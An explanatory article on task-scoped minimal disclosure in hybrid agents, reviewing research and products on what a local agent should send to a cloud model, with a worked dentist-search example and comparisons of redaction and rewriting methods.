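# Task-scoped minimal disclosure: what a cloud model should see when a local agent delegates a subtask

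## What a local agent sends to the cloud, and what counts as too much

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a job in steps. It plans, calls tools such as a calendar or a web search, reads the results and continues. Some agents run wholly on a provider's servers. A hybrid agent runs on the user's own phone or computer, where a small language model does most of the work, and sends the harder parts to a larger model in the cloud. It sends each part in a message, to which it tends to add stored information about the user, such as an address, an appointment or a detail from an earlier task.

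Under task-scoped minimal disclosure, a local agent may send a piece of information to the cloud only if the delegated subtask needs it, and only in the least specific form that still works. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this rule the privacy goal of a program that runs on the device and edits each message before it goes out.

### The arrangement

The *local controller* is the trusted agent software on the device. It runs on a small model, plans the job, uses the tools and decides when to call the cloud. The *cloud model* is the more capable model on a provider's servers. The *subtask* is the part of the job that goes to the cloud model. The *payload* is everything the controller sends in one delegation, both the instruction and the supporting context.

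Between tasks the controller keeps a *working state*, which Seeam and colleagues divide into a profile and a task history. The profile holds stable facts that the user supplied: name, address, contact details, insurance, payment details and long-term preferences. The task history holds material from earlier jobs, which can include retrieved documents, past decisions, the model's intermediate reasoning and preferences it inferred. The history grows with every job, so more material could end up in a payload.

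They write the construction of a payload as

$$P = \mathrm{Pack}(r, \tau, W)$$

where $r$ is the user's request, $\tau$ the subtask and $W$ the working state. The formula is only bookkeeping, but it separates two things that most work on prompt privacy treats as one. The user writes $r$. The provider receives $P$, which the controller has put together from $r$ and $W$, and which may contain facts the user did not mention that day. Since the cloud model cannot look into the device for itself, the payload is the one place where somebody can control what it learns. An agent that runs wholly in the cloud has no such gate, because the cloud model stays in the loop and gathers context with every tool call.

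A local agent calls the cloud mainly because small models are still much weaker at long jobs. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *EdgeWise* using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run locally, solved 19.1% of the tasks at the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 74.2%. Shi and colleagues then trained the small model to do the easier steps itself and pass the difficult ones to GPT-5.5. Together the two models solved 71.9%, with about six handovers per task, and the bill for the cloud model fell from $90 to $57. Other subtasks, such as a search for dentists, go to the cloud because they need current information from outside the device.

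Companies have begun to sell this division of labour. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, described AI companies and hardware makers shifting more model computation from remote data centres to local devices. In September 2026 Perplexity released a version of its agent that splits a single task between cloud models and a model on the user's Mac. The agent can also start a task in the cloud and hand its confidential portions to the Mac, according to Nuñez (2026) in *Your files stay put*. Gangwar (2026), in *Perplexity can now split your tasks between the cloud and local AI*, adds that the software identifies private files and information automatically. Wherever the task starts, some program has to decide what the cloud may see.

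In a hybrid agent that program is usually the small model, and the *EdgeWise* experiments give two reasons to worry about how it will behave. The first concerns how much context it sends. Shi and colleagues tried five ways of briefing GPT-5.5 at a handover: the full history of the task, the previous step alone, the last three steps, the full history without the small model's own reasoning, and a selection of relevant steps. The full history gave the best results and cost the most, and the history without the reasoning gave the second-best results. They concluded that designers should not compress context indiscriminately. That is right for accuracy and cost, which they measured, but they did not measure privacy. The history of a coding task is mostly commands and error messages, whereas a personal assistant's history contains appointments, addresses and complaints, and a controller tuned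 only for task success will learn to send them.

The other worry is that the local model may have poor judgement. In a variant where a separate judge decided before each step whether to call the cloud, the system solved 71.9% of the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini as judge, but only 50.6% with the untrained Qwen3.5-9B judging its own need for help. This is only weak evidence about how well a model decides what to tell the cloud, which is a different skill from deciding when to call it. But using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge would not protect privacy, because it is itself a commercial cloud model and it read the full history at every step.

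### Ten items for a dentist

In an invented example, similar to the dental appointment Seeam and colleagues use to illustrate their design, a user tells the agent, "Find me a dentist near home who takes my insurance. My tooth hurts, and I can only go after work this week." The controller delegates the search for candidate dentists to the cloud model, but chooses among the candidates and makes the booking itself. Its draft payload contains the instruction to search and ten *items*, which are separable pieces of information.

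| Item in the draft payload | Where the controller got it |
|---|---|
| Tooth pain | The request |
| After work this week | The request |
| Home address | The profile (the request mentions "near home") |
| Insurance carrier | The profile (the request mentions "my insurance") |
| Insurance member number | The profile |
| Date of birth | The profile |
| Free calendar slot, Thursday at 17:30 | The calendar on the device |
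| Weekly physiotherapy | An earlier task |
| A former dentist's name | An earlier task |
| "Worried about cost" | The controller's own guess |

Every item on the list could plausibly help with the job as a whole. The clinic will probably ask for the member number and date of birth, the physiotherapy takes up one evening a week, and the user may want to return to the former dentist or avoid that practice. But the cloud model only has to return a list of dentists who might be suitable.

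### What counts as too much

Seeam and colleagues define over-disclosure relative to that smaller job. An item in a payload is over-disclosure if either of these conditions holds:

1. No form of the item is necessary for the subtask to succeed.
2. Some form of the item is necessary, but the payload states it more specifically than the subtask requires.

The controller therefore makes up to two decisions about each item. The *necessity decision* is whether the cloud model must receive the item in any form. If so, the *granularity decision* is how specific that form should be, for example a city or a street address.

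Neither condition depends on sensitivity, so sending a trivial preference is over-disclosure if the search doesn't need it, while sending a symptom the search depends on is not. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) labels the spans of a user's query that are essential to the task and, separately, those that are sensitive but inessential. It counts over-disclosure only when a span of the second kind reaches the cloud model. An irrelevant remark about the weather would therefore be over-disclosure under Seeam and colleagues' definition but not under the one in *Need to Know*. The difference is small in practice, since few people mind a provider seeing such remarks, but it affects what an evaluation counts as a leak.

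Huang and colleagues also name the opposite mistake, *over-removal*, which is withholding or blurring an item the subtask needs to succeed. If the controller removes the insurance carrier, the cloud model can return ten well-reviewed dentists nearby, none of whom takes the user's insurance. The user has then given up some privacy for a useless list, and the controller may have to ask again.

Over-disclosure comes in three forms. In *carryover*, which Seeam and colleagues call prior-task residue, the payload includes an item from an earlier task that has no role in the present one. In their example, a user shares free times to schedule a client meeting, and those times later turn up in a dinner reservation. The physiotherapy and the former dentist's name in the dental payload are also carryover. An item from an earlier task can still belong in the payload. If the user had asked for "the same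 practice as last time", the former dentist's name would have been relevant.

*Irrelevant items* have no function in the subtask, wherever they came from. Searching for dentists doesn't require a date of birth or a member number. "Worried about cost" is probably irrelevant too. The user also never said it, so it may be false, and the provider can't tell it apart from the facts around it.

The second condition of the definition is *excessive specificity*. The draft gives the user's street and house number, but the search requires only an approximate location. The search also requires only a rough indication of when the user is free. The request already specified evenings this week, and the draft adds a particular half-hour on Thursday.

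The definition is hard to apply because the controller has to decide, before it sends anything, what the cloud model would return without a given item. Whether the item is needed also depends on what counts as success. A search that omits the tooth pain will still return dentists, but perhaps none with an urgent appointment. Some items can also substitute for one another. If the payload includes "after work this week", the Thursday slot looks unnecessary, and vice versa. A controller that judged each item against the full draft and then removed every item that looked unnecessary could remove both. So whether an item is necessary depends partly on what else is in the payload. Seeam and colleagues make a similar point about risk. They ask designers to assess sensitivity over the whole payload, because items that are harmless individually can reveal something together.

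### Whom the rule guards against

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do and which parts of a system are trusted. In theirs, Seeam and colleagues trust the device, including the controller, its model, its tools and the stored data, and assume a secure connection. They treat the cloud model's provider as "honest-but-curious", meaning that it performs the subtask faithfully but can read the payload and its metadata. They count everything in the payload as disclosed, whatever the provider promises about how long it keeps the data. Someone with this access could infer attributes that the user never stated, or link separate delegations into a profile. A model could also memorise sensitive details from the payloads.

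This is a common starting point for work on delegation. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same two assumptions about device and cloud, and assumes the provider can store every exchange in a consultation and analyse them together. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) also assumes an honest-but-curious cloud by default, but its guarantees extend to a malicious cloud that returns arbitrary responses, because the device enforces them. The user approves in advance which view of their private material the cloud gets, and the device limits what more the cloud can learn from the exchange.

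Seeam and colleagues do not address prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a web page or document and the agent mistakes it for instructions. They also exclude attacks on the small model, malicious local tools and compromised devices. Any of these could defeat the rule from the inside, since the controller is what applies it. What the controller later gives to a clinic's booking site is also a separate matter, because the clinic is a different recipient with a different purpose and may have good reason to want a name and a date of birth.

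They also exempt whatever the subtask reveals by its nature, such as the fact that somebody searching for a dentist wants dental care. Wang and colleagues disagree, and treat the purpose of a request as something the user may want to hide. In their tests on 100 tasks, a cloud model still identified the purpose 93–99% of the time after the device had removed the sensitive values. The exemption matters little for a toothache, but a person searching for a clinic that treats sexually transmitted infections may give away more through the subtask than through any of the items around it.

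### Older rules of the same kind

The law required this sort of restraint from organisations long before agents needed it. Article 5, point (c), of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets out the principle of data minimisation, under which personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. British law has the same wording, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to identify the minimum amount of data their purpose requires and to hold that much and no more. Because the data must be adequate, holding too little is also a fault, which is the legal counterpart of over-removal. The counterpart of carryover is in point (b) of the same article, which restricts organisations to specified purposes and bars further processing that is incompatible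 with them.

American health law offers a closer analogy for a single message. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) contains a "minimum necessary" standard. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that covered entities, such as hospitals and health insurers, must take reasonable steps to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the intended purpose. An organisation may write a standard protocol for each type of routine disclosure, but it must review unusual disclosures individually. The designer of a local controller faces much the same choice between setting a fixed policy for each kind of subtask and judging every payload individually.

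The standard has exceptions, and the one for treatment is relevant to delegation in general. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the standard does not apply to "Disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment". HHS's *FAQ 208* cites this exemption in response to the worry that the standard would keep clinicians from information they need. The rule-makers preferred to risk disclosing too much when a patient's care was at stake. Neither the standard nor the exception governs the dental search, because the user's phone is not a covered entity and a cloud model that lists dentists is not treating anyone. But if the user had asked the cloud model what the pain might mean, the reasoning behind the exception would have some force, because a detail that looks superfluous to the controller might change the answer.

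A third source is philosophical. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) explains privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social context, such as health care or education. Judging it requires specifying five parameters: the information's subject, sender, recipient, type, and transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing one parameter can change whether the flow is appropriate. For example, nobody would object if a user gave a former dentist's name to a new dentist who wants the old X-rays. If the same name appears in a search sent to a cloud provider, the subject and type are unchanged, but the recipient is new and the user did not choose to send it.

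Huang and colleagues fit delegation into this scheme. The user is the sender and the remote model is the recipient; the subject is the person the information is about, who need not be the user; the type is the attribute disclosed; and the transmission principle is task necessity. The choice of task necessity makes the rule strict, and it comes from the minimisation tradition in law, not from contextual integrity. Nissenbaum declines to equate privacy with secrecy or data minimisation, and she sees no presumption in favour of stopping a flow. Necessity is one transmission principle among many. If the principle were consent, sending the physiotherapy schedule would not be a violation when the user was happy to share it. The task-scoped rule would still keep the schedule on the device, because the subtask does not need it.

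Nissenbaum also reports that she is increasingly persuaded that a further parameter should be added: how the recipient uses the information. Her collaborator Anupam Datta had urged this on her. A user's interests and a provider's are most likely to conflict over use, since a provider might delete a query after answering it or keep it to train the next model. A local controller can't check which happens, and it can't control the payload after sending it.

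## Why removing names and numbers is not enough

Any protection therefore has to be applied before the payload leaves the device. The usual method is redaction, which removes or masks certain types of items, such as names and phone numbers, whatever the task. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes the normal arrangement, in which a redactor sits between the code that assembles a prompt and the code that calls the model. It replaces each name or number with a label such as PERSON_1, so the provider receives only the label. The service can restore the real value afterwards if the output needs it.

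Huang and colleagues use a peanut allergy to show why redacting by type cannot settle what a cloud model should see. If a user asks for snacks to take on a hike and adds "I'm allergic to peanuts", the model needs that information. If the same user mentions the allergy while asking for a Python script that renames files, the model doesn't need it. The fact, the person and the provider are the same in both requests, and only the task differs. A redactor that works from a list of types must either mask allergies in both requests, which spoils the first, or leave them in both, which leaks a medical fact in the second.

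### What a redactor looks for

Most of the studies below compare against Presidio, Microsoft's toolkit for finding and masking personal data. Its detectors first search the text for entities, which Microsoft defines as spans that can directly identify an individual. Some detectors, such as the one for credit card numbers, match a pattern and run an arithmetic check on the digits, while others use a language-processing model to find names and places. A software component called an operator then replaces, deletes or encrypts each span. Presidio's documentation uses "context" to mean the words around a span, not the task. The software uses those words to help determine whether a string of digits is, for example, a phone number.

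Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the built-in types of personally identifiable information (PII). They include names, places, dates and times, email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers, and nationality, religion or political group, along with official numbers from eleven countries. There is no type for a diagnosis, an allergy, a lost job or a family situation. A developer can add types, but a type for allergies would hide the allergy from the model planning the snacks, which needs it, as well as from the model writing the file-renaming script, which doesn't.

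On the draft payload for the dental search, the built-in types would probably catch the date of birth and the former dentist's name, neither of which the search needs. But the date type covers relative dates and times of day, so the redactor could also mask "after work this week". The location type lists cities and regions but not street addresses, so the redactor could mask the city and leave the house number. No type on the list covers the physiotherapy or "Worried about cost". In that case, the cloud model would not have the town or time it needs to find a dentist, but it would still see that the person has physiotherapy and worries about money.

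Some redaction errors are simply missed items, and Microsoft warns on the home page of its *Presidio* toolkit that automated detection may not find all sensitive information. Newer redactors miss less. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model small enough to run on a laptop, which labels every word of a text in a single pass (OpenAI, 2026). On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic test set, OpenAI measured 94% precision (the share of flagged items that were correct) and 98% recall (the share of personal items that the model found).

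Privacy Filter still sorts text into eight fixed types: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI describes it as context-aware, but it uses context to distinguish a private person's details from public information, without considering what the recipient needs. Developers can adjust how readily it flags text, but they have to train it further to change what it looks for, whereas the items a cloud model needs change with every subtask. OpenAI also warns that in medical, legal and similar settings, excess redaction can remove context needed for later decisions.

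People also disagree about what a redactor should remove, which limits how much better detection can help. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested redactors on 200 documents, hand-labelled to separate items that nobody should share in any setting (mandatory redactions) from contextual ones. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, and the largest commercial models, with tools, averaged 0.71. When 85 people worked on a subset of the documents, they agreed with 89.4% of the mandatory labels but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. The document alone is often not enough to settle the contextual cases, but a local controller at least has the subtask as context.

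The type of a personal detail is only a limited guide to whether a task needs it. Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026), in *CAPID*, give the example of a warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain, two children and a home in Springfield, who asks how to reduce fatigue after long shifts. An ordinary redactor masks all four details, although the answer depends on the job and the back pain. The researchers used language models to build 2,307 questions of this kind, and human annotators corrected the labels that marked each personal detail as relevant or not. The questions depended on 56% of the health details, 52% of the occupations and 48% of the locations, so for those three types, the type alone barely helps predict whether a detail is relevant.

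Names and codes looked different, at 1% and 0%, but those figures depend heavily on the study's design and give only limited support for masking both every time. The researchers generated each topic around a pair of detail types that would matter to the question, and they left names and codes out of the pairs. In a counterexample from Seeam and colleagues, "order two cakes from Alice's Bakery", a filter that removes names also removes the shop. A fixed rule is safer for account numbers, since a search for candidates rarely depends on one.

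### From redacting to rewriting

Research on delegation started from the idea that a local model could rewrite the query instead of redacting parts of it. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) defined the problem as Privacy-Conscious Delegation, in which a system must produce the best answer it can while revealing as little private information as possible to the stronger cloud model.

The paper's own system, also called PAPILLON, has three steps. The local model turns the user's query into a new prompt without the private details. The cloud model answers that prompt. The local model then reads the answer alongside the original query and writes the final response. In one example, a user wants to paraphrase a text message saying that a named customer's clothes are ready and that she has a white suit for sale. The local model asks the cloud model to paraphrase a message about "a customer's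 attire and a suit for sale", and can restore the name in the final response.

To test this, they assembled PUPA, a set of 901 real queries from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The queries covered three categories: job, visa and other applications; financial and corporate information; and quoted emails and messages. They held back 237 queries for testing and drew on the rest to tune the local model's prompts. A judge model assessed whether each answer was at least as good as the one the user originally received.

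The cloud model, GPT-4o-mini, met that standard on 88.2% of the original queries and 77.2% of the redacted ones. Llama-3.1-8B, run locally on the unredacted queries, reached 81.5%, so sending redacted queries to the cloud gave worse answers on average than not using the cloud at all. PAPILLON, with the same Llama model on the user's side, reached 85.5% and revealed 7.5% of the private items. Its score was just four points higher than the local model's, and human raters agreed with the judge's verdicts only about two-thirds of the time.

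The 7.5% depends on what Li and colleagues counted. For a query with private items $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a rewritten prompt $q'$, they defined leakage as

$$\mathrm{Leak}(q') = \frac{\text{number of items } p_j \text{ that appear in } q'}{n}$$

Li and colleagues obtained the items by having GPT-4o-mini redact each query and collecting what it removed. The measure therefore covers only what GPT-4o-mini treated as private. If it missed a medical condition, PAPILLON could forward the condition without it counting as a leak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are private but harder to extract, and they chose their three categories partly because people state names and companies outright in them. *PAPILLON* defined the delegation problem, but its formula counts an item as leaked whether or not the cloud model needed it. A later system, *Privacy-R1* (2025),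 used reinforcement learning on PUPA and a medical dataset to separate replaceable personal information from information critical to the task.

*Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping sensitive details in a prompt only if the task needs them. Its method, which Huang and colleagues abbreviate to PUFT, runs a local model in three stages. The model identifies the subject area and the task, separates the sensitive details that are essential to an answer from those that are not, and then rewrites the prompt without the nonessential ones. The user can accept the rewrite, edit it or go back to the original.

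Their running example shows how hard the second stage is. A woman writes that she is Jane, a single parent of two, that she has just been diagnosed with diabetes, and that she is looking for affordable treatment options. PUFT keeps "diabetes" and drops the name, the children and "affordable". The name can be dropped, but she asked for affordable treatment, and a list of options that ignores cost doesn't meet that request. Ngong and colleagues nevertheless present this division as correct.

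They also used a large judge model to measure oversharing in 11,305 single-turn conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had posted. The model found that 2,849 of them (25.2%) clearly included sensitive details that the task did not need. On 20 of these prompts, PUFT and Presidio both scored about 0.7 for privacy, but PUFT scored 1.0 for usefulness and Presidio scored 0.89. PUFT's advantage in usefulness is plausible, but 20 prompts are too few to establish its size.

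Ponomarenko and colleagues later tested PUFT's method on their own labelled questions. Running on Llama-3.1-8B, it correctly set aside 86% of the irrelevant details it found, but recognised only 34% of the relevant ones as relevant. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it recognised only 0.5% of the relevant ones. On real questions from Reddit, the 8B version recognised 52% of the relevant details and set aside 55% of the irrelevant ones. A small model not trained for this task tends to discard details that the question needs.

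### A benchmark that fixes the labels first

To measure both kinds of error at scale, researchers need many queries labeled with the details the task requires. Real conversations are a poor source because most contain no irrelevant private detail and none come with labels. Huang and colleagues built DelegateCI-Bench, a set of 3,167 samples, and for most of the queries they settled the labels before generating the text.

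A program draws a combination of subject area, type of task, personal attributes, person concerned and style of disclosure. It assigns some attributes to an essential set, $\mathcal{E}$, and others to a non-essential sensitive set, $\mathcal{N}$. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes a natural-sounding request that contains all of them. GPT-4o sees only the finished request and sorts the details again, and the researchers keep the sample only if the two assignments largely agree. About 85% of samples passed. In roughly 15% of draws, the program adds a trap. It may put the same attribute in both sets for different people, so that only one person's illness matters, or it may choose a task such as a letter, where the recipient's name looks sensitive but has to stay.

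This gives clean labels, but their accuracy depends on the program's rules. By default, the program never treats a personal attribute as essential for translation, summarisation, code generation or information retrieval. That rule suits the file-renaming script, but it is doubtful for translation because, as Ngong and colleagues point out, a translator needs the exact text. It is wrong for a search like the dental one, where it would mark both the toothache and the user's location for removal.

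Two other sources offset the artificiality. Huang and colleagues selected about 50,000 single-turn English queries from 352,000 real WildChat conversations. A scoring model picked 656 that exposed private details the task did not need, and 345 remained after GPT-4o labelled them. These belong to the general group of 2,217 samples. The remaining 950 samples are medical and test whether a rewriter removes too much. The researchers took multiple-choice questions in the style of medical board exams and had GPT-4o copy out the phrases that decide the answer and insert clinically irrelevant personal details. A rewriter that treats all health information as private will delete those phrases and lead to a wrong answer.

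### How the methods compared

The evaluation used 1,600 held-out samples, with GPT-4o as the cloud model. For the general group, usefulness is the share of final answers that a judge model rated at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the unprotected query. For the medical group it is the share of correct answers. A sample counts as leaking if even one non-essential detail survives. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model that writes the final answer, the results were:

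| Method | General: samples leaking | General: essential details kept | General: answers as good | Medical: samples leaking | Medical: essential details kept | Medical: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | n/a | n/a | 100% (by definition) | n/a | n/a | 79.5% |
| Local model alone | n/a | n/a | 87.2% | n/a | n/a | 60.7% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 96.2% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 95.3% | 64.2% |
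| PAPILLON | 3.0% | 52.4% | 92.2% | 46.7% | 61.7% | 49.2% |
| PUFT | 5.1% | 40.6% | 92.7% | 28.5% | 41.9% | 62.8% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 59.8% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

On general queries, Presidio left non-essential details in 89.6% of samples, since debts, family troubles and illnesses are not among the types it detects. On medical questions, it leaked such details in only 1.8% of samples, presumably because most of the inserted details were names, dates and places. But accuracy on those questions fell to 64.2%, from 79.5% without protection, even though Presidio kept 95.3% of the essential phrases. The few it masked may have mattered a great deal, because its date type includes periods of time, and the answer to an exam question can depend on whether a symptom has lasted three days or three months.

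PAPILLON and PUFT leaked far less than Presidio on the general queries, and by this count less than the trained rewriter. PAPILLON's 3.0% is hard to reconcile with another reported figure, that 4.6% of individual non-essential details leaked. Both did badly on the medical questions. PAPILLON leaked in 46.7% of samples and still answered fewer questions correctly than the local model alone, so the user would have lost privacy and got worse answers. PUFT kept only 41.9% of the decisive phrases and scored two points above the local model. The trained rewriter leaked in 4.2% of medical samples and scored six points above the local model.

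The benefit of any of these methods depends heavily on the local model. With the weaker Qwen-2.5-1.5B writing the final answers, the trained rewriter's medical accuracy was 41.2%, against 34.0% for that model alone. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 62.0% and 47.3%. Presidio scored higher than the rewriter in both settings, at 64.2%, but the comparison is uneven because GPT-4o's answer went straight to the user in the Presidio condition, while a small model wrote the final answer in the others. Still, good rewriting can be wasted if the local model cannot use the cloud model's answer.

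The general queries are also fairly easy. Without any help from the cloud, Qwen-2.5-7B matched or beat GPT-4o's answer on 89.9% of them, slightly more often than GPT-4o did after Presidio had redacted the query. They are therefore a better test of leakage than of whether delegation was worthwhile. The trained rewriter had an advantage over its rivals, which ran on prompts alone, because it was trained on the same benchmark with a score that detects leaks in much the same way as the evaluation does. A judge model that also looked for information that could be inferred and for revealing combinations of details flagged many more of the same rewrites.

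### How the rewriter learned

Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the rewriter, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters. For each query, the model writes eight versions, and a formula combines the two sets of labels into a single score for each version. Training then makes the versions that scored above the group's average more likely.

First it checks for leaks. A detail counts as present in the rewrite $y$ if all its content words appear there, or if BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, exceeds a threshold. The BERTScore test prevents the model from escaping the penalty by paraphrasing. If any detail from $\mathcal{N}$ is present, the score is −1, whatever else the rewrite contains. An empty rewrite also scores −1, since otherwise the model could avoid every leak by writing nothing.

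If there is no leak, the formula raises $\rho$, the fraction of essential details that the rewrite keeps, to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This makes the first few details worth more than the last, so the model gets a clear signal early in training, when it keeps very little.

The result is then multiplied by a penalty for length. Without one, the model could pad the rewrite with harmless material in the hope of matching more essential details. If $|y|$ is the length of the rewrite and $\ell^*$ a target length that a stronger model's rewrite provides, the complete score is

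$$R(y) = \begin{cases} \rho^{\alpha} \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - |y|/\ell^*}\right) & \text{if nothing leaks} \\ -1 & \text{if anything leaks} \end{cases}$$

The dental search can illustrate the score with invented numbers. In this example, the essential details are the tooth pain, the evenings this week, the user's area and the insurance carrier. A rewrite keeps the first three and drops the carrier, so $\rho = 3/4$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first factor is $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. The rewrite has 44 words against a target of 40, which is 10% too long, so the second factor is $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$. The score is about 0.78. If the rewrite also mentioned the physiotherapy, the score would be −1.

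The formula weighs all essential details equally, so the example scores 0.78 without the carrier, even though the list may be useless without it. The formula also penalises leaks much more than omissions. Suppose the model is unsure whether the carrier belongs in $\mathcal{E}$ or in $\mathcal{N}$. Including it, at the same length, raises the score from 0.78 to 0.90 if it is essential and lowers it to −1 if it is not. Including it therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of a leak is below about 6%. A model trained this way should leave out most doubtful details, which fits the finding that the rewriter kept only 59.8% of the essential details in general queries.

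To test the score's privacy and essential-detail terms, Huang and colleagues retrained the model without each one. Without the privacy term, the model learned to copy the input, and the share of general samples that leaked rose from 8.0% to 49.7%. Without the essential-detail term, leakage fell to 3.3%, but the share of essential details kept in medical questions fell from 71.0% to 29.9%, because a nearly empty rewrite now scored best. They did not try removing the length penalty, so its contribution is unknown. These results are good evidence that a rewriter needs both sets of labels. A score based only on leaked identifiers, like the leakage measure in *PAPILLON*, would reward the nearly empty rewrite.

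Rewriting also carries a risk that redaction does not, because a language model can invent details, while a redactor can only mask what is already in the text. In 7.2% of the rewrites that Huang and colleagues examined, a judge model found sensitive details that the original query did not support. The rate was 6.6% for the trained rewriter and 9.2% for PAPILLON. In one case, the query described a young child who suddenly turned pale and stopped running, and the rewriter added that the child had been playing with a pet Chihuahua. Li and colleagues saw something similar in 2024, when PAPILLON received a request to rewrite an email and sent the cloud model a question about cost-effective transport. An invented detail can mislead the cloud model, and the provider may store it as a fact about the user, although it exposes nothing true. An obvious safeguard would be to compare each rewrite with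 the original on the device before sending it. Huang and colleagues also recommend that future systems include explicit constraints against such inventions.

They also concede that their labels simplify contextual integrity by marking each detail as either essential or not, for one recipient and one transmission principle. Real norms come in degrees, depend on roles and purposes, and can shift during a conversation. A yes-or-no label can be too coarse even within a single request. The search needs only part of the home address in the dental payload, so the full address belongs in neither set.

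## Cutting the subtask so that it needs less

Whether an item is necessary also depends on which part of the job goes to the cloud, a choice made before anyone labels the item. Huang and colleagues' labels take the task as given, and so does Seeam and colleagues' definition of over-disclosure, where the subtask $\tau$ is an input to the payload. A controller that delegates a whole job can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still send most of the user's profile, because the whole job needs it.

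### Three cuts of the same job

There are at least three ways to divide the dental request. The cloud model could make the entire booking. It could find suitable dentists and leave the rest to the device. Or it could only advise on what kind of appointment suits tooth pain. Each version needs a different share of the ten items in the draft payload:

| Item in the draft payload | Whole booking | Search for dentists | Advice on the appointment |
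|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth pain | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| After work this week | Needed | Needed | No |
| Home address | Needed | Approximate area only | No |
| Insurance carrier | Needed | Needed | No |
| Insurance member number | Needed | No | No |
| Date of birth | Needed | No | No |
| Free slot, Thursday at 17:30 | Needed | No | No |
| Weekly physiotherapy | No | No | No |
| A former dentist's name | No | No | No |
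| "Worried about cost" | No | No | No |
| Items needed | 7 | 4 | 1 |

To make the booking, the cloud model has to fill in the clinic's form, which requires the member number, date of birth and full address. It also needs the Thursday slot, with "after work this week" as a fallback if another patient has taken that time. A real form would also ask for a name and phone number, so the count of seven is, if anything, too low.

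No version of the subtask needs the last three items. Cutting the subtask better doesn't remove them, so the controller still has to judge each item separately.

The narrowest subtask is not always the best one. The advice would probably be "an urgent appointment with a general dentist", which a small model could have worked out, and the device would still have no list of dentists. If the controller then ran its own web search, the search company, rather than the cloud provider, would receive the area and perhaps the carrier. Delegating the search for dentists discloses three more items than asking for advice, but it gets the user current information about clinics, which the device lacks.

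Splitting a job into many small delegations can also undo the benefit. Suppose the controller asks the cloud model about the appointment, then about clinics in the area, and then which of them take the user's insurance. Each payload contains only an item or two, but the provider can combine all three, so disclosure should be measured over the whole job.

### Keeping the job on the device

A job that stays on the device discloses nothing to the cloud model, and for some jobs this also gives better results. *P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that routes parts of a prompt between a small local model and GPT-4o. The local model splits the prompt into sub-tasks, flags those that contain personal data and estimates whether it can handle each one. It does not split a prompt that contains a single request.

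A fixed rule then determines where each sub-task goes. Unflagged sub-tasks go to the cloud. A flagged sub-task stays on the device if the local model can solve it. Otherwise the local model paraphrases it for the cloud, and a pattern matcher checks the paraphrase for identifiers such as phone and card numbers. If the matcher finds one, the sub-task stays on the device. The local model then combines the answers and puts the user's details back in.

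Ryu and colleagues tested this on 600 real queries from PUPA, the collection that Li and colleagues assembled for *PAPILLON*. With Gemma4:e2B as the local model, GPT-4o judged the routed answers at least as good as its own on 69.0% of queries, and 15.6% of the listed private items reached the cloud. The same small model alone matched or beat GPT-4o on 87.7% of queries and sent nothing to the cloud. The other two small models they tested also did better alone than with routing, at 84.3% versus 68.2% and 65.7% versus 60.2%.

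So on these queries, routing gave the user worse answers and less privacy. One likely reason is that paraphrasing removes context the answer depends on, a risk Ryu and colleagues acknowledge. The result probably doesn't extend to the dental search, because the user has already supplied most of the material for PUPA's applications and emails, whereas a local model has no record of which clinics have a free evening this week.

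Routing also depends on the local model detecting private information. On a second set of 160 prompts, some containing names and card digits, the system sent none of those identifiers to the cloud with Gemma4:e2B as the local model, but 66.3% of them with Llama3.2:3B. Because the rule sends every unflagged subtask to the cloud, even one the local model could have solved, some of those leaks may not have benefited the user.

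### Routing private files to a local model

Perplexity's Hybrid Compute feature, which splits a task between the cloud and the user's Mac, applies the same idea to files and steps. A cloud model breaks the task into subtasks, keeps web research and long-range planning in the cloud, and passes anything that touches private files, local data or actions on the device to an agent on the Mac. In a demonstration that Nuñez describes, a lawyer updated a draft brief against privileged case files on the Mac while a cloud agent looked up public case law. Perplexity says that only anonymised legal questions left the computer.

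Perplexity's Privacy Gate, a classifier that runs on the Mac, checks prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs before they go to the cloud, according to the fact sheet in MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026). Perplexity has published the classifier, and its model card, *pplx-pii-masking*, describes a model of about 600 million parameters with two outputs. One labels each span of text as one of nine types, the eight in OpenAI's Privacy Filter plus a catch-all for other personal data. The other scores the sensitivity of the whole conversation.

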